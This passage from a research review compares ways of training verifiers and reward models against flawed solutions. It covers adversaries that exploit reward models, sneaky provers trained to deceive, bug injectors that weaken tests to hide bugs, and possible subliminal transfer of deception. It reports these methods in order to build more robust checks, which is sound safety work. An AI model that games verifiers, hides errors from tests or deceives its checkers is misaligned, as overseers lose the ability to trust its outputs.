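R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, and R₂ is the score from a second reward model. T is the average score that the first model gives to an ordinary model's responses to the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues put both scores on a common scale and tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. C is a penalty of 25. (They give it as −25, which must be a slip, since subtracting it would raise the reward.)

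In the made-up scores below, λ is 10 and T is 0.

| Response | R₁ | R₂ | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good response | 1.5 | 1.5 | −13.5 |
| Gibberish that only the first model likes | 1 | −2 | 21 |
| Gibberish that neither model likes | −2 | −2 | −27 |
| Subtle error that both models miss | 1.5 | 1.5 | −13.5 |

The adversary learns to write responses that the first model scores highly and the second scores low. If both models miss a subtle error, they score the response as if it were good, so the adversary isn't rewarded for writing it. This limit, which Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, is serious for verifiers of mathematics, where the errors that several models miss are the most dangerous.

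Disagreement is also informative only when it is large. In a simulation where a third reward model stood in for human values, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for the adversary's. Bukharin and colleagues therefore kept only responses with far more disagreement than usual. They paired each with an ordinary response, which they labelled as better, then added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch.

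The adversary began as an 8-billion-parameter model and attacked three leading reward models, of 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversary's response higher than another response but human judges preferred the other one. The adversary succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. Models that only maximised the reward model's score succeeded in at most 24%, and mostly wrote decent responses with odd formatting. An adversary evidently doesn't need to be as large as the model it attacks, at least when the exploits are crude.

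The attacks were also crude, and no person would find them convincing. One reward model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to responses with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to text without punctuation. The attacks transferred poorly between reward models, so a developer would need to train an adversary against each new verifier instead of reusing old attacks.

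After two rounds of this training, the attack no longer worked, but the reward model had trained on that same attack, so this is weak evidence that it would resist others. The more useful test was to train a language model on the reward model's scores and see when quality began to fall. With real preference data, the language model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model.

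Most of the benefit was stability. The best quality reached at any point in the simulated setting was only slightly higher, and accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. A much simpler method, which adds comparisons with random responses to other prompts, also performed fairly well but was less stable. Stability is useful in a verifier that will supply rewards because it gives a developer more time to notice that something has gone wrong.

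### A frozen solver and a sneaky translator

Kim and Lee's variant of the prover-verifier game seems to be another way to keep deception out of the deployed model. They train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it receives the solver's solution and the true answer, and must write a convincing solution that ends with a different answer.

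Separating the jobs solved the accuracy problem. The solver and faithful translator together got 56.9% of the test problems right, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game. This was almost the same as the solver's own 57.0%, because the faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The sneaky translator needed more training steps in round 2 than in round 1, which suggests that the verifier was becoming harder to fool.

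However, the two translators probably share weights. Kim and Lee describe a translator that receives either role with equal probability and has one combined reward. The natural reading is that this is a single network, though they don't say so outright. If so, the model whose text users read has also been trained under a prompt that includes the words "Your goal is DECEPTION". Only the solver, whose text users don't see, hasn't been trained this way.

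The faithful translator can also mislead the verifier, because it has to present a wrong answer whenever the solver is wrong. Kim and Lee's proof treats both translators as trying to trick the verifier in such cases. The reward they use in practice gives less incentive to do so. For each problem, it compares four translations, and if the solver's answer is wrong, a translation that scores above average loses points in proportion to its score. But one that scores below average loses even more, so the translator does best by scoring just above average. Since the solver fails on 43% of test problems, the translator could face this incentive regularly in training.

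Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check. In their example, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem is to find the total. By round 8, the faithful translation includes 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the correct answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky one has the same multiplication but gives 126 as the total. The two differ only in the final answer, so the verifier has to do the missing addition itself.

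Giving the sneaky translator its own weights would be easy. Kim and Lee train the translator with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. A developer could train one add-on for each role and release only the faithful one. This would take almost no extra storage and would also show whether the shared weights had been helping or hurting the verifier.

### Bug injection in software

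Code researchers have tried both separate and shared adversaries. An early paper, *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021), trains two separate models with the same architecture. A selector chooses a small change to make to a Python function, such as swapping two arguments, and a detector tries to find and repair it. The selector learns to choose the changes that the detector handles worst, and the researchers discard the selector after training.

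With one architecture, the detector found and repaired 24.2% of 2,374 real bugs, compared with 21.2% when it was trained on randomly inserted bugs. With another, the figures were 24.0% and 20.6%. The two kinds of training gave almost the same results on randomly inserted bugs, so the benefit appeared mainly on real bugs.

But training with the adversary made the detector more likely to flag correct code. The first architecture recognised 47.5% of corrected functions as free of bugs after training with a random selector, but only 32.9% after training with the learned one. The second architecture fell from 52.5% to 28.6%. When Allamanis and colleagues inspected 1,000 warnings from their best model about popular packages, only 19 pointed to real bugs. One cause was that the selector sometimes made changes that had no effect, which the training data still counted as bugs. A developer who trains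 an adversary needs reliable ground truth and plenty of correct solutions, or the verifier may catch more wrong answers but reject more correct ones.

Later work has mostly trained fixers, which must repair broken programs. Unlike a verifier, a fixer always starts with a broken program, so it never has to recognise correct work, and tests determine whether its repair succeeded. These experiments are still informative about how to train the adversary.

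Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, used one 32-billion-parameter model in both roles with shared weights. As the injector, it breaks a codebase and weakens the tests so that they no longer reveal the bug. As the fixer, it sees the tests that the injector removed and repairs the code. If s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the injector's reward is:

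- −1 if the bug fails a set of automatic validity checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The reward is 0.775 for a bug that the fixer repairs in one attempt out of eight, 0.1 for one that it repairs half the time, and −0.8 for one that it never repairs. A sneaky prover, by contrast, gets its highest reward for an error that the verifier never catches.

Simply asking the injector for a bug worked worst. It kept making one-line changes, such as replacing var = 0 with var = 1, from which the fixer learned little. Asking it to delete large pieces of code gave better bugs, and mixing this with reversals of past changes to the project gave the best ones. The reward mattered much less. An injector rewarded only for valid bugs, with no feedback from the fixer, did almost as well as one that got that feedback. Wei and colleagues suggest that a single number is too noisy a signal for the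 injector to learn what makes a bug hard. Someone designing an adversary might therefore gain more from better instructions than from a cleverer reward.

The fixer improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks, built from real software problems, measure only repair ability. The same weights were also trained to plant bugs and hide them from tests, which is close to the sneaky role. Wei and colleagues warn that others could misuse this ability.

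*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the bug injector and the fixer separate weights. Both start from the same 30-billion-parameter model, but each trains on its own rewards and continues from its own latest version each round. A frozen teacher model also attempts each repair. The injector earns a reward when the fixer can learn from the bug, either by copying the teacher's successful repair or by comparing its own successes and failures.

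The fixer's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 31.7%. Liang and colleagues' own version of Self-Play SWE-RL reached 29.1%, or 29.9% with help from the same teacher. The remaining gap of 1.8 points could come from the choice of training tasks or from the injector's reward, so it isn't evidence that separate weights produce better bugs. The results do show that the fixer can improve steadily over several rounds when the injector has separate weights.

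In a preliminary test, Liang and colleagues also found that the fixer failed all four attempts on 47 of 63 injected bugs. Reinforcement learning has nothing to compare when every attempt fails, so they added the teacher. A verifier would mostly avoid this problem, because a wrong solution comes with a label and the verifier can learn from it even if it is fooled every time.

### What separation costs

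Training an adversary takes a lot of compute. Bukharin and colleagues report that an ordinary run took 224 GPU-hours: 32 for the reward model and 192 for the language model trained with it. Each adversarial round added 192 hours for the adversary and 32 for a new reward model, so two rounds brought the total to 672. A prover-verifier game also trains a prover in every round, so much of this compute is needed for any trained adversary, separate or not. Using a separate one adds compute mainly because the developer has to train the deployed model separately at the end.

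A separate adversary's errors may also be less like the deployed model's own. Allamanis and colleagues found that their selector produced bugs that were "hard to find, but not necessarily realistic". Swapped arguments made up 23.8% of its bugs but 11.9% of real ones, and wrong comparison operators made up 7.4% of its bugs but 17.1% of real ones. A deployed model playing a sneaky role would have some of this problem too, since it also writes errors on purpose. An adversary copied from the latest deployed model shouldn't be much worse, but an old copy or a different model might be. In either case, mixing in natural errors from the deployed model is a sensible precaution.

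Style may be a bigger problem. If the deployed model writes all the correct solutions and the adversary writes all the wrong ones, a verifier can do well by recognising which model wrote each one. Bukharin and colleagues' extra pairs have this weakness, because the ordinary response is always the better one. They got the best results with about 1,000 pairs and worse results with more. They attribute the decline to a lack of variety, but it could also happen if the reward model had learned to recognise the adversary's writing.

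*TraceForge* (2026) describes a similar failure in a system that trains a critic to tell genuine reasoning from generated reasoning. A critic smaller than the generator "fitted shortcuts" within a few hundred steps. It scored well on held-out pairs but gave the generator nothing to learn from, so the developers switched to a critic at least as large as the generator. Small verifiers that judge correctness may not have this problem, because telling real text from generated text is much closer to judging style, and Kirchner and colleagues' small verifiers did become more robust. Still, the result shows that high accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't rule out shortcuts.

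The verifier's data should contain correct and wrong solutions from both models, in roughly equal numbers, so that authorship gives no clue to correctness. The adversary will write good correct solutions only if it is rewarded for them, which is an argument for having the copy play both roles. Further rounds should also help, as they did in Kirchner and colleagues' game with the SRC reward, and a developer can check the result with the same kind of small discriminator.

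Finally, the developer has to secure a model that is good at deceiving the verifier. If the same verifier checks the deployed model's work, an attacker with the adversary's weights or the collection of its best solutions can learn how to get bad work past it. The adversary might also be misaligned more broadly, as models trained on wrong answers sometimes are. Liang and colleagues recommend using automated bug injection only in authorised, isolated environments with access controls. A maths adversary needs fewer precautions because it only has to write text and can run without tools or internet access.

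Deleting the adversary removes most of this risk. The developer could keep the last version to test future verifiers, but the poor transfer between reward models suggests that an adversary trained on an old verifier is a weak test of a new one. It seems better to delete each adversary and train another when needed.

### Can deception leak through the adversary's outputs?

The adversary's solutions remain in the training data after the adversary is gone. The verifier only reads them, and if the deployed model later trains against the verifier, it receives only scores. So in the basic design, the deployed model never trains on the adversary's text.

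The risk comes from reusing the adversary's data, because research on subliminal learning suggests that text can pass on a model's traits without mentioning them. This could apply even to the adversary's correct solutions, which are the most tempting to reuse for training a solver because they pass every check against ground truth. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard subliminal learning experiment. A developer prompts a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, has it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tunes a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes picks up the obsession, and may begin its answer with "Purrfect!" when asked about its favourite animal.

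By analogy, a solver trained on the adversary's correct solutions could pick up some of its tendency to deceive, and filtering by correctness would not prevent this. None of the studies above tested this. The effect could be stronger or weaker here, because the adversary's disposition comes from training, not from a prompt, and maths solutions are a different kind of text from number sequences.

Researchers also disagree about how widely subliminal learning occurs. Cloud and colleagues, who described it in 2025, found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Schrodi and colleagues found it in Gemma-3-4B-it. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is correct, developers who fine-tune with LoRA have the most reason to worry. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so the GPT results are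 hard to interpret.

A verifier that writes an analysis may quote the flawed step, and training on that analysis rewards it for producing the adversary's words. If one model both writes and checks solutions, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, this training changes the deployed weights. The developer can exclude quoted passages from the loss, as Wu and colleagues did with their inserted errors, so that the model reads them without learning to write them.

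Other precautions take little effort. The developer can label everything the adversary writes, including correct solutions, and keep it out of any dataset used to train a model to generate text. The developer can also avoid publishing it, because a later model might train on the published copy. A small experiment would show whether the correct solutions are safe to reuse. The developer would fine-tune one copy of the solver on the adversary's correct solutions and another on the deployed model's correct solutions to the same problems, then compare how often each copy deceives.

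## How can one tell which source makes the more robust verifier?

The best test would be to train one verifier on each source of flawed solutions, then attack each verifier with a newly trained adversary of the same kind. Nobody seems to have done this for all five sources. Developers more often report accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, which is weak evidence of robustness. For example, the bug detectors that He and colleagues studied did very well on inserted bugs and badly on real ones.

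*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifiers that supply rewards in reinforcement learning, similarly concludes that a verifier's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its robustness during training, because its errors shift as the model it trains improves. The harm an error does depends less on how common it is than on whether the model can find and repeat it.

### What learning theory guarantees

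Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, worked out how many examples a verifier needs under different definitions of success. Suppose a developer chooses a verifier from a finite collection H, and one member of H judges every step correctly. The training solutions are random draws from some distribution D, and each label gives the position of the first wrong step, if there is one. The developer picks any verifier in H that makes no mistakes on m examples. If

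m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, that verifier errs on at most a fraction ε of new solutions from D. The reason is that a verifier with a higher error rate than ε gets through m examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Adding this up over all the verifiers in H gives at most δ. For about a million verifiers (2²⁰), an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, 1,700 examples are enough.

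This works for any source of flawed solutions, but the guarantee covers only solutions drawn from the distribution D. Balcan and colleagues point out that the verifier's own feedback may cause a shift away from D. If the verifier objects to a step and the model rewrites it, the new solution no longer comes from D.

They therefore define a stronger goal: on most problems, the verifier must accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one, whatever produced it. The same formula applies, with m now counting problems, if each problem has only a few correct solutions, the developer has all of them, and the set of possible steps is finite. The developer stops each correct solution before each of its steps in turn and adds every possible wrong next step. For a problem with one correct solution of four steps, and 1,000 possible steps, that makes 4 × 999 = 3,996 wrong solutions. Any wrong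 solution must leave the correct path at some step, so this set covers every possible first wrong step.

This is procedural corruption carried out exhaustively. It is impossible for ordinary prose, where the number of possible next steps is practically unlimited. The method also marks a valid solution as wrong if the developer didn't list it.

If a problem can have many correct solutions and the developer sees just one of them, chosen at random, many more examples may be necessary. The developer can still build a verifier that never accepts a wrong solution, by accepting only what every verifier consistent with the data accepts. For it to accept a share 1 − η of the correct solutions on all but a fraction ε of problems, the number of examples must be of the order of

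(1/(ηε)) · (|H| + ln(1/δ))

The bound now depends on the size of H instead of its logarithm. With the same numbers as before and η = 10%, the constants in the proof give about 727 million examples.

Balcan and colleagues prove that this dependence on |H| is unavoidable in the worst case. In their hard example, each verifier in H rejects a different set of solutions, and only one of these sets is actually wrong. The learner sees only correct solutions, each of which rules out at most one candidate, so it needs roughly as many examples as there are candidates. A single wrong solution, labelled as wrong, would identify the right verifier immediately.

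These formulas show how much harder it is to guarantee robustness than accuracy. A developer can't use them to decide how much data to collect, because nobody can usefully count the verifiers that a language model could become.

### Learning from solutions that adapt

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. Solutions arrive one at a time and may depend on the verifier's earlier verdicts, as an adversary's would. After each verdict, the verifier learns whether the solution was correct. The theory bounds the verifier's total number of mistakes.

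If the verifier follows the majority of the candidates in H that have been right so far, every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with a million candidates it makes at most about 20 mistakes. A verifier that may never accept a wrong solution can make far more mistakes, because it has to reject whenever any remaining candidate would. The table gives the paper's upper bounds for 2²⁰ candidates.

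| Wrong solutions the verifier may accept | Most mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 1,447 |
| 2 | 184 |
| 19 or more | 20 |

Every mistake in the top row is a rejection of correct work, which is the price of never accepting a wrong solution.

The paper also compares training on the verifier's own interactions with training on recorded interactions between a generator and an expert checker. In the worst case, training on the same number of recorded examples raises the rate of accepting wrong steps by a factor proportional to the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the collection of verifiers is. The rate rises because the verifier wrongly rejects a correct step, and the generator responds with solutions that hardly appear in the recordings, including one with a hidden error. This favors sources that respond to the current verifier, such as a sneaky prover or a separate-weight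 adversary, but a worst-case result doesn't establish how large the benefit would be for language models.

### How many tries does it take to fool a verifier?

A verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers may seem good enough. If someone submits n independent wrong answers and the verifier accepts each with probability p, the chance that it accepts at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

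| Share of wrong answers accepted | 1 try | 100 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

An ordinary held-out test can't reliably show which verifier is more robust. If a verifier rejects all of 1,000 wrong answers, the developer can be 95% confident only that its probability of accepting a wrong answer is below about 0.3%. At that rate, the chance of at least one acceptance is still 26% in 100 tries and 95% in 1,000.

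Real attempts to fool a verifier are rarely independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that four earlier analyses assume they are, and investigates whether a verifier's errors cluster among a model's solutions to the same problem. Suppose a verifier accepts every wrong answer to 1% of problems and none to the rest. Its average error rate on wrong answers is still 1%, and the chance of fooling it on a random problem stays at 1% even after 100 tries. But every wrong answer to a vulnerable problem succeeds, so a model can learn to rely on wrong answers there.

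Optimising against a verifier can expose weaknesses that random sampling misses. Suppose a wrong solution fools the verifier only if it has five particular features, and a random wrong solution has each of them independently with probability one in ten. Random sampling finds all five about once in 100,000 tries, so the verifier would almost certainly pass a test with 1,000 random wrong answers. But if its score rises a little with each feature, a search that keeps every change that raises the score can find the features one at a time, in about 5 × 10 = 50 tries.

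Under reinforcement learning, an error that appears in 1% of solutions at the start can become the model's usual answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests this with small models and verifiers that make either random or systematic errors. In one systematic case, the verifier accepts any wrong answer close enough to the true number, so it might accept 44 minutes instead of 45 in the exam problem. Across the studies covered by *Checking the Checkers*, random errors mostly slowed learning, but when the model could exploit a verifier's acceptance of wrong answers, its progress stalled or collapsed.

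Testing with too small an attack can greatly overestimate how much protection training gives a verifier. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained a search-engine model to resist small edits to text, such as swapped letters and repeated words. An attack that could try about 8,000 edited versions of a passage succeeded 9% of the time against the trained model and 72% of the time against the same model without this training. When the attack could try about 131,000 versions, it succeeded 78% of the time against the trained model and nearly 100% of the time against the untrained one.

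### A fair comparison

A fair comparison would use a grid in which each row is a source of flawed solutions for training and each column is a source for testing. The diagonal shows the held-out accuracy that developers usually report, and the other cells show whether training on one source helps a verifier catch errors from another. A final column shows how well a new attacker can fool each verifier.

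Several conditions would keep the comparison fair:

- Every verifier starts from the same model and trains on the same problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. A second version could hold spending equal instead, which would favour rule-made errors because they cost almost nothing.
- All verifiers face the same test solutions. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares two model-based verifiers of code, but measures each on the outputs of the model it had trained. The paper warns that such figures don't compare the two on a shared set.
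- The developer adjusts each verifier's threshold until it accepts, say, 95% of the deployed model's correct solutions. Otherwise the strictest verifier would look the most robust.
- The attacker is new, never supplied training data to any of the verifiers, and gets the same starting weights, reward and number of training steps against each one. Training steps to the first exploit, which Kirchner and colleagues counted, are more informative than success rates when nearly every attack succeeds eventually.
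- A small discriminator tries to separate right from wrong solutions in each training set. If it succeeds, the verifier could have learned the same surface cue.

Filling in the attacker column takes the most compute. Training one verifier on each of the five sources and one on the mixture gives six verifiers. If each is trained three times to average out chance, and each copy is attacked by three new adversaries, the experiment needs 54 attacks. Bukharin and colleagues needed 192 GPU-hours to train an 8-billion-parameter adversary, so 54 attacks would take about 10,400 GPU-hours. A large AI company could easily supply this much compute, and so could some academic groups.

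### Which cells are filled?

The table shows which studies bear on each cell. They used different tasks, models and measures, so their numbers can't be compared across cells.

| Trained on | Tested on natural errors | Tested on rule-made errors | Tested on errors people inserted | Tested against a trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors | Zheng and colleagues | Empty for verifiers of solutions; one study of code (below) | McAleese and colleagues | Kirchner and colleagues |
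| Procedural corruption | He and colleagues; Chi and Wang; Allamanis and colleagues | He and colleagues; Allamanis and colleagues | Empty | Empty |
| Tampering | McAleese and colleagues | Empty | McAleese and colleagues | Empty |
| Sneaky prover | Kirchner and colleagues | Empty | Empty | Kirchner and colleagues |
| Separate-weight adversary | Chen and colleagues; Allamanis and colleagues | Allamanis and colleagues | Empty | Bukharin and colleagues |

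*Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023) tested bug predictors on automatically generated bugs, and those trained on real bugs did worse on every measure than those trained on generated ones. He et al. found the opposite failure, in which models trained on generated bugs did poorly on real ones. So neither kind of bug seems to substitute for the other. Even a close match between training and test errors may not be enough. Wu et al.'s inserted errors covered nearly all of their models' natural ones, yet the models still handled the natural errors much worse.

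Allamanis and colleagues come closest to a proper comparison of two sources. They trained one version of a detector on random examples and another on adversarial ones, then ran the same tests on both. Kirchner and colleagues attacked two kinds of verifier under nearly equal conditions, one trained only on natural errors and the other also trained on provers' solutions.

Other entries are weaker evidence than they appear. McAleese and colleagues studied critics that write reviews, and the critics trained without tampered code may have had less data. In their test on natural errors, Kirchner and colleagues changed both the verifier and the solutions. Bukharin and colleagues tested their reward models with the kind of attack the models had trained on and, as Tamber and colleagues point out, did not try standard attacks.

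The most important empty cells are in the attacker column. None of these studies trained a verifier on rule-made errors or tampered solutions and then measured how long a new adversary needed to exploit it, so it is unknown whether training on a sneaky prover's errors makes a verifier more robust than training on errors made by contractors or programs. It is also unclear whether verifiers trained against a sneaky prover catch errors that people hide on purpose.

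### A completed grid for a related kind of model

Tamber and colleagues did complete a grid for models that score text, though with different sources from the five discussed here. Its rows are training methods and its columns are attacks. The table gives the attacks' success rates against a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The first three attacks edit a bad response until it scores above a good one. The fourth succeeds if inserting an unrelated sentence into a good response raises its score.

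| Training | Letter and word edits | Swaps guided by the model's gradients | Natural-looking word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Letter and word edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Small shifts in the model's representation of words | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
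| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| All four | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Each method that targeted one of these attacks protected against it better than any other single method. The benefits carried over unevenly to other attacks. Training on inserted sentences made the reward model somewhat more robust to edits, but it made a model that ranks search results slightly easier to fool with edits. Combining all four methods generally gave the most robust models, although a method that targeted one attack occasionally worked better against it.

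None of the methods trained on natural-looking word swaps, and an attack using them succeeded at least 96% of the time against every model in the table, though combined training raised the average number of edits the attack needed from 49 to 83. If Tamber and colleagues had tested only the attacks used in training, they would have missed how vulnerable the models remained.

Adversarial training somewhat reduced performance at high strength. For an 8-billion-parameter reward model, combined training at medium strength raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 66.9% to 67.8%, but high strength lowered it to 67.1%. Loss on held-out data was also slightly worse at high strength (0.158) than without adversarial training (0.157). Performance fell further in some settings, such as when the strongest version of one method cut a search model's score on a set of common questions from 51.6 to 42.5.

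Yet when Tamber and colleagues trained language models on these reward models' scores, the high-strength version produced better results than the ordinary one, despite its worse held-out loss. A judge model rated the high-strength version's responses better in 46.5% of comparisons and the ordinary version's better in 42.5%, with the rest tied. The medium and high strengths did not differ significantly. The advantage is small and rests on a model's judgment, but it is direct evidence that a reward model with better held-out performance can be worse for training.

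A larger verifier isn't necessarily more robust either. Letter and word edits succeeded 84% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of strong reward models, and 57% of the time against the 3-billion-parameter version.

These attacks often turned text into gibberish, so the numbers don't apply to convincing mathematical errors. A sneaky prover's subtle mistakes might transfer better or worse between verifiers. Still, the experiment shows that such a grid is practical and that its off-diagonal cells can change the conclusion.

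### Does mixing sources help?

*SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) tested a mixture of human-written and synthetic examples. Its verifiers read a long document and decide whether it supports a claim. For the synthetic examples, GPT-4o wrote true claims from summaries of documents, then corrupted the claims by adding unsupported facts or contradicting the source. The human-written examples came from ANLI, an existing collection of short texts paired with claims. The table gives F1 scores for Llama-3.1-8B, the only model tested with the mixture.

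| Further training | Their own synthetic test | Summaries of long documents | Financial reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Human-written only | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Synthetic only | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Both | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The mixture did best on two of the three tests, but it beat the synthetic claims alone by only 0.01 and 0.02. On the summaries, no mixture improved on the original model. One kind of synthetic claim, built from chains of argument in the document, also reached 0.82 on the synthetic test without any human-written examples. The mixture had more training data than either source alone, which may explain some of its advantage. Elaraby and Maheswari used about 17,000 human-written examples but only about 4,000 pairs for a synthetic set.

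Their results on types of error are more useful to someone designing wrong answers. Training on both unsupported and contradictory claims generally worked better than training on unsupported claims alone. Qwen-2.5-7B on the synthetic test was the exception. It started with a score of 0.86, and every kind of synthetic training lowered that score, so extra wrong answers can hurt a verifier that is already good.

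Other evidence for mixing is also indirect. McAleese and colleagues' critics did worse without tampered code, and He and colleagues' mixture worked only when the real bugs came last. So a mixture row in the grid should use the same total number of examples as the other rows, and test more than one order and proportion.
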